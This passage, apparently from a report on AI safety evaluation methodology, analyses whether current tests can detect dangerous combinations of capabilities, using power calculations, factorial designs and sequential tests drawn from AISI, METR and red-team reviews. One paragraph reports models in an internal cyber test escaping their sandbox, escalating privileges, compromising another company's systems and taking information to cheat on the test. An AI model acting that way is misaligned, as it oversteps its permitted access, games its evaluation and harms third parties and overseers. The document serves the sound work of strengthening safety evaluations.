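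An evaluator could also use their eight capability labels to choose which pairs of skills to test. The labels form only 28 pairs, so the evaluator could test a few skills for each pair instead of all 211,575 pairs of skills. This assumes that skills with the same label are interchangeable, which they may not be. For example, one file-reading skill might open only expense reports while another can open password files, so testing the first would provide little evidence about the second.

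### Do interactions come with main effects?

Most of these methods assume that few factors matter. Many evaluators would also assume that an interaction is likely only between factors that have main effects, a principle called effect heredity. This principle would justify screening the ten parts for main effects first and then testing interactions only among those that pass.

Software failures give some support to the idea that only a few factors matter. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that for one web server, about 40% of failures depended on a single setting and another 30% on two. Three or fewer settings accounted for almost 90%. NIST's guide states that for most software, testing every combination of six settings is enough to find all errors. But these figures include only failures that people found, and failures that need seven settings are among the hardest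 to find. There is no comparable count for AI agents.

Whether heredity holds depends on the shape of the interaction. The table compares two ways to search ten parts with 784 trials in a factorial design. In the first, the evaluator tests all 45 pairwise interactions with a Bonferroni correction. In the second, the evaluator tests each main effect at the 5% level, then tests interactions only between parts whose main effects were significant, correcting for the number of pairs left. The rates are for trials with neither part, A only, B only and both, and σ is 50 points throughout.

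| | Harm only with both (0%, 0%, 0%, 20%) | Reversal (30%, 10%, 10%, 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects of A and B | 10 pp each | 0 pp each |
| Interaction | 20 pp | 40 pp |
| Chance of finding it by testing all 45 pairs | 32% | 99% |
| Chance of finding it after screening main effects | 48% | about 0.25% |

Screening helps with the conjunctive pattern, because both parts have main effects and the shorter list of pairs allows a less strict cut-off. With the reversal, the pair passes the screen only if both parts pass by chance, which happens in about one in 400 experiments. A screen would probably also have dropped map-reduce in Gringras's sycophancy test, because its opposite effects on different models almost cancelled out.

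The conjunctive pattern also loses its advantage if the evaluator screens each part with everything else off. A and B then each have an effect of exactly zero, so screening finds the pair no more often than the reversal. The evaluator has to screen within a factorial design, where some trials have the other part on.

The assumption that dangerous pairs are rare can fail too. If the audit of ClawHub is right that about 4% of pairs carry a real risk, each of the twelve large configurations in the 13-configuration array would contain about 2,900 risky pairs. Even if only a small fraction of these led to harm, harm might appear in all twelve configurations, and the results would not show which pairs were responsible.

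## Whether current evaluations could detect a dangerous combination

The results so far give a sceptic the materials for an argument that current evaluations would probably miss a dangerous combination:

1. Some serious harms depend on several capabilities being present together.
2. Evaluators test few of the possible combinations.
3. They run so few trials that only a very large effect would show.

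The argument applies more strongly to systems that users can extend than to fixed products. It also applies more strongly to harms that occur in a few per cent of runs than to harms that occur in most of them.

### Do serious harms depend on combinations?

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) advises developers to evaluate how capabilities interact as well as each capability alone. It notes that its risk categories overlap, since someone could use a highly autonomous model to help with a cyberattack.

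CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a real incident from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited an unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved between systems and took information that helped them cheat on the test. These steps require different abilities, and failing at one of them might well have stopped the attack. But this was a single sequence of events, with no comparison run in which the models lacked one of the abilities, so no one can tell from it how much the combination added.

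One objection is that capabilities rise together, as Zhu's benchmark scores did, so a model that can carry out a whole attack will usually do well on tests of the separate steps, and evaluators would see warning signs in those tests first.

That reply is decent for abilities in a model's weights but much weaker for the tools and software that people attach later. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors in software. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. This is a simple effect of the scaffold, not an interaction, because the comparison involves only one model. Still, it shows that a low score for a model alone can be a poor guide to what the model can do with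 added software. Barnett and Thiergart also note that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing pieces from material in its prompt.

The sceptic only needs some serious harms to work this way, and that much seems safe to grant.

### Which combinations do evaluators run?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI also runs capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness. It gives recent models five runs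 at each task. AISI says that these tasks test specific skills in isolation, which is why it built the ranges.

The ranges do vary both the model and the number of tokens (units of text) it may use. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets. This is an interaction between model and budget, but AISI does not estimate its size.

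METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by how long a human expert would need. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Human experts have been timed on only five of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR picks one scaffold for each model using a separate set of practice tasks, then launches six runs of every test task. METR warns on the same page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

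METR also came close to a crossed experiment when it changed its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect and ran five models on the same tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But separate tests for each model don't show whether those two were more sensitive than the other three, which would be an interaction between model and scaffold. A stable difference also looks doubtful, because o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect on the old tasks, but 116 and 119 on the new suite.

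The largest published trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory varied only one factor, access to large language models (LLMs). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs during eight weeks of tasks that model the production of a virus. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the LLM group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet group.

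Hong and colleagues did test for interactions between LLM access and four characteristics of the participants, though only for the task of growing cells. None was significant (*p* = 0.90, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.38). A test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success significantly in the internet group (odds ratio 1.95, *p* = 0.020) but not in the LLM group (1.84, *p* = 0.075). Hong and colleagues tested the difference between the groups directly, which many researchers fail to do, and found no significant evidence that LLMs made reasoning ability matter less (*p* = 0.90). However, these tests had little power. If a characteristic split the participants into equal halves, the minimum detectable interaction would be about 44 percentage points, while the average effect of LLM access on this task was 13.5 points.

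System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's test results, often omit the numbers needed for such calculations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine disclosures by developers. Only one result across the nine included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and none of the disclosures included the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent. Kaur calls the review preliminary. It covers nothing newer than Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Kaur wasn't looking for crossed designs.

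| Evaluation | What the evaluators varied | Amount of data | Interaction reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber ranges | Model and token budget | 10 attempts for recent models | In words, without an estimate |
| METR, old and new testing software | Model and software | 5 models on the same tasks | None, only a test for each model |
| Hong and colleagues | Access to LLMs | 153 people | Four, between access and participants' characteristics |

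None of these evaluations switched two capabilities on and off in all four combinations.

### The case for end-to-end tests

The best objection to the sceptic is that evaluators don't need four cells, because an end-to-end test already runs the combined system. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reused data from The Last Ones, describes an agent with the security tools of Kali Linux and additional cyber tools. The agent had to combine reconnaissance, stolen passwords, reverse engineering and movement between machines. If a danger comes from having all of these together, this test can reveal it without an estimate of the interaction. Mythos Preview's three successes showed that it could complete the whole attack, and a factorial experiment could not have made that clearer.

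The sceptic can reply that the test covers only the configuration AISI ran. Mythos Preview initially failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came first. AISI then tested a later version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Anyone who had concluded from the first result that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range would have been wrong about the later version.

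The two results may not reflect a change in ability. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.21 for zero successes in ten against three in ten, and *p* = 0.37 for the newer checkpoint's six completions of The Last Ones against the earlier one's three. Chance could therefore explain either difference.

Token limits also affect the results. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time, but says this limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and did the same on the sixth when the limit was removed.

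Testing only the strongest configuration can rule out greater danger from weaker ones only if no component suppresses harm. METR's search for a suitable scaffold goes some way towards testing the strongest configuration, but the scaffold that does best on practice tasks may not be the best one for an attack. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers vary the conditions most likely to increase harm, including scaffolds, computing budget, fine-tuning and users' training. Hong and colleagues also warn against applying their result to models with extra scaffolds and tools.

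How much this matters depends on how far test results fall below the thresholds for concern. AISI has set out a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. It considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as results approach those thresholds. An agent that fails the first step of every attack probably won't become dangerous when a customer adds one more tool, but an agent that already completes 22 of 32 steps may.

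Judging that margin is difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract and that evaluators have to measure proxies. They can't check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they may test whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on the subject. Such a proxy could miss a harm that requires both knowledge and practical help.

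### How large an interaction could these samples reveal?

If an evaluator did run all four cells, with *n* independent runs in each and a success rate near 50%, the earlier formula gives the interaction a standard error of 1/√*n*. The minimum detectable interaction is then 2.8/√*n*. The table also gives the minimum for 95% power, which uses 3.6 instead of 2.8.

| Runs per cell | Smallest interaction, 80% power | Smallest interaction, 95% power | A sample of this size |
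|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 pp | 161 pp | AISI's runs of one capture-the-flag task |
| 10 | 89 pp | 114 pp | AISI's attempts at one cyber range |
| 38 | 45 pp | 58 pp | The biology trial, split into four |
| 100 | 28 pp | 36 pp | Questions per cell in *More Is Not Always Better* |
| 500 | 12.5 pp | 16 pp | Sycophancy items per cell in Gringras's experiment |

A harm that appears only in combination can produce an interaction of at most 100 percentage points, so five runs per cell would be too few to detect it on this measure. With ten runs per cell, the combination would have to take the agent from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding for the interaction to be detected.

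Partial scores don't help as much as one might hope. Mythos Preview's ten attempts at The Last Ones averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 17.7. Even if those seven runs had been identical, the standard deviation between runs would be 6.9 steps. If the other three cells varied as much, the minimum detectable interaction would be

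2.8 × 2 × 6.9 / √10 ≈ 12 steps

which is twice the gap between Mythos Preview and the next best model.

A suite of many tasks can detect smaller interactions. Under the earlier task-by-task formula, with the same illustrative 40 points each for variation between tasks and between runs, the minimum detectable interaction is about 10 points for METR's 228 tasks at six runs per cell. Using only the 31 long tasks raises the minimum to 26 points. AISI has six tasks of eight hours or more, and with five runs per cell the minimum would be 61 points. The METR figures are optimistic because its tasks come in related families. Recent models also succeed almost every time on AISI's longest tasks, which leaves little room for a second capability to raise the success rate.

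Low success rates limited the biology trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, but the observed baseline was 6.6%. At that baseline, they estimate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (a rise to about 17.5%).

If the researchers had also given half of each group a second aid, such as a better interface, there would have been four cells of about 38 people. With a success rate of roughly 6% in every cell, the interaction would have a standard error of 7.6 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 21 points. That is smaller than the 45 points in the table but more than three times the baseline rate. The estimate also relies on the normal approximation, which is poor here because each cell would have only about two successes.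 It assumes that all four rates are 6%, which is impossible with an interaction of that size. If the whole increase fell in the cell with both aids, the results in that cell would vary more, and the minimum would rise to roughly 28 points.

Small trials can still rule out large effects. The ratio of the two success rates in the main outcome was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. For the tools that the participants had, this interval excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study might want to detect.

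The table also uses the least favourable success rate and the most demanding question. If an evaluator only wants to know whether the combined system can ever cause the harm, one success is enough to show that it can. Ten runs have an 80% chance of producing at least one success when the true rate is 15%. Comparing the system with a control that never succeeds requires a higher rate, because Fisher's exact test needs at least five successes in ten to give a significant result. The true rate must be about 58% for 80% power. Both figures are well below 89 points, so the sceptic's claim that samples can detect only enormous effects is too strong for direct tests.

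But a harm can be serious even if it happens in fewer than 15% of runs, because an attacker can try again. Ten runs will miss a harm with a 1% rate about 90% of the time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models evaluations as tests with limited sensitivity and takes the highest level of danger they detect as the estimate. This estimate is a lower bound on the danger.

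### What zero successes prove

The 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which the chance of no success in *n* independent runs, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 38 | 8% |
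| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

If the earlier checkpoint had attempted Cooling Tower ten times and failed every time, its true success rate could still have been 26%, close to the 30% observed for the newer checkpoint.

The upper bound on the rate of harm applies only to the configuration and kind of task tested. After 100 runs without harm with tool A and 100 with skill B, each rate is probably below 3%. If the two have not been tested together, the upper bound for the combination is still 100%. Testing the combination lowers that bound, but how far depends on the number of runs. If all four configurations (neither, A alone, B alone, and both) have ten runs each without harm, the estimated interaction is exactly zero, yet the combination might still cause harm in a quarter of runs while the other three never do.

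Kaur gives two reasons why the number of independent runs may be smaller than it looks. One is that benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, which makes the responses clustered. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between responses, the variance of the average is 3.4 times what it would be for independent prompts. As a rough guide, 520 prompts then provide as much information as about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

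Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how unclear the unit being counted can be. On four of 328 held-out prompts (1.2%, 95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), the model gave a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card counts prompts rather than harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, and the share of those that were harmful can't be calculated from the published figures.

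The other problem arises when an expert adapts each attempt to the last one. The attempts then aren't independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If a red team (people who try to make a system misbehave) spends a week attacking one configuration and fails, *n* is 1, and the upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 95%.

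Kaur rightly doesn't conclude that a skilled week of work is nearly worthless. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against a dangerous system and against an acceptable one. If it would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, failure is nine times as likely for the acceptable system (90% against 10%), so one failed campaign cuts the odds of danger to a ninth. If it would succeed 90% of the time against both, failure leaves the odds unchanged.

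Evaluators can estimate the chance that they would detect a dangerous system by using a positive control, a system known to be dangerous. For combinations, they could give an agent a pair of tools known to enable an attack and check how often the red team discovers it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. Reporting that rate would help considerably in answering the sceptic, though it would only show how well the team finds combinations like the planted one.

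### Concluding that a capability is absent

An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no effect, and a small experiment often fails to reject that assumption. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, written by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reverses the burden of proof. Its test starts by assuming that the success rate is at or above a safety threshold *p*₀, and the evaluator may conclude that the rate is lower only if the data contradict this. At a 5% significance level, a system whose rate is at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of being cleared, and an evaluator who runs too few trials can't clear the system at all.

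To show that the success rate is below a 1% threshold, an exact test needs 299 runs with no successes. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would still fail about a quarter of such tests by succeeding at least once. Allowing one success raises the requirement to 473 runs but gives this system a 92% chance of passing. Ten runs with no successes can't support even a claim that the rate is below 25%.

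Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, which lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each run, the evaluator updates the ratio of the data's probability under an acceptable success rate to its probability under the threshold rate. With 0.1% as acceptable and 1% as the threshold, each clean run multiplies the ratio by 1.009 and each success divides it by 10. Under the usual limits for a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the system and a 20% risk of wrongly failing it, the evaluator clears the system when the ratio reaches 16 and fails it when the ratio drops to 0.21. If no run succeeds, the evaluator clears the system after 307 runs. A success in the first 80 or so runs fails the system immediately, and a later one cancels the effect of about 254 clean runs.

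Stopping a test early reportedly saves up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is absent. That would be valuable for cyber ranges, where a single attempt can use 100 million tokens. However, the number of trials needed stays in the same order of magnitude, and evaluators have to fix the stopping rule in advance.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This supports the sceptic's complaint about sample sizes even for single capabilities. Testing a combination requires the same number of runs again, because runs with other configurations don't count towards it.

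They also provide corrections for testing many capabilities at once. Suppose an evaluator tests 45 pairs of capabilities against the 1% threshold, and ten of them have a rate of exactly 1%. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing such a pair, the chance of clearing at least one of the ten is 40%. A Bonferroni correction for 45 tests keeps this chance below 5%, but it requires 677 clean runs of each pair instead of 299, or about 30,500 runs in total.

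Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections, whereas the recommendation here is for strict ones, but both favour caution because the tests start from different assumptions. A strict correction makes it harder to report a danger in an ordinary test, which assumes there is none, but harder to report safety in this test, which assumes there is a danger.

### Which claims can an evaluation support?

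Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities, while Kaur calculates upper bounds and considers it an overcorrection to call safety benchmarks worthless. They mean different things by a bound: Kaur's is a limit on how often a fixed system causes harm under a stated test procedure, which a large enough sample can establish. Barnett and Thiergart want a limit on what anyone could get the model to do with any scaffold, training or tools. More runs of the same test can't establish that limit, so they can't rule out a dangerous combination that nobody has tried.

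Kaur asks how much a clean result, one with no observed harm, should shift belief between two possible rates of harm for a fixed system, *p* and half of *p*. If *p* is 1%, 138 clean prompts are twice as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one, and 457 are ten times as likely. AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, has 520, which is more than either number. If *p* is 0.1%, however, 520 clean prompts lower the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent trials, no clean result can halve those odds once *p* is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such rare harms, but doesn't claim to know which harms are that rare.

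Comparing two systems' rates of harm takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one system's rate. Kaur finds that AdvBench has only 22.6% power to detect a fall in the rate of harm from 1% to 0.5%, and that 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts for each system with a two-sided test. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes even more. Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of harm from 1% to 0.5% in an agent without a network scanner but does nothing once the agent has one. The interaction is half a percentage point, and detecting it takes about 10,900 independent prompts for each of the four combinations of safeguard and scanner, or 43,500 in total.

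An evaluator with 520 prompts could therefore reasonably claim that one tested configuration causes harm less than 1% of the time on prompts like these, but not that a safeguard works equally well with and without the scanner.

### False alarms and misses

Researchers conventionally accept a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, which treats a false alarm as the more serious mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues think safety research should reverse these priorities, because failing to notice that a model enables a catastrophe is worse than investigating a harmless model. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter, which takes about 65% more trials than 80% power at the same significance level.

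An evaluator who can't run more trials can lower the cut-off to miss fewer dangerous pairs, but this raises more false alarms. In the earlier experiment with 400 trials, the interaction has a standard error of 10 points. Suppose the true interaction is 28 points for dangerous pairs and zero for harmless ones, and only increases in harm count as alarms. With the usual cut-off of 19.6 points, the evaluator misses 20% of dangerous pairs and raises a false alarm for 2.5% of harmless ones. With a cut-off of 8.4 points, the evaluator misses 2.5% of dangerous pairs and raises a false alarm for 20% of harmless ones.

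Now suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the pair is dangerous. With the cost of one false alarm as the unit, the expected costs are:

- usual cut-off: 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.025 ≈ 2.0
- lower cut-off: 0.1 × 0.025 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.4

The lower cut-off has about a fifth of the expected loss. It remains the better choice as long as the odds that the pair is dangerous are above 1 to 100, because missing a dangerous pair is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The odds are probably above that for a pair with an obvious route to harm, but they might not be in a blind search through the 211,575 pairs of ClawHub skills, where a 20% false alarm rate would flag about 42,000 harmless pairs.

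Kaur applies the same reasoning to clean results. If deploying an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to *L*. If the odds start even and *L* is 100, the evidence has to reduce them a hundredfold. This takes 914 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1% and the safe rate is 0.5%, 9,203 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,096 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

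These numbers depend on the starting odds and on which rate counts as acceptable. If the evaluator starts with a 10% chance of danger, 478 clean prompts are enough in the 1% case. If only a rate of zero is acceptable, the requirement starting from even odds falls from 914 to 459, because a clean result distinguishes 1% from zero more easily than from 0.5%. Evaluators can dispute these choices, but using a fixed 5% level involves similar choices that are left unstated. At a 1% rate of harm, all of these samples are small enough for an ordinary benchmark, but each is at least 45 times the number of attempts a model gets at a cyber range.
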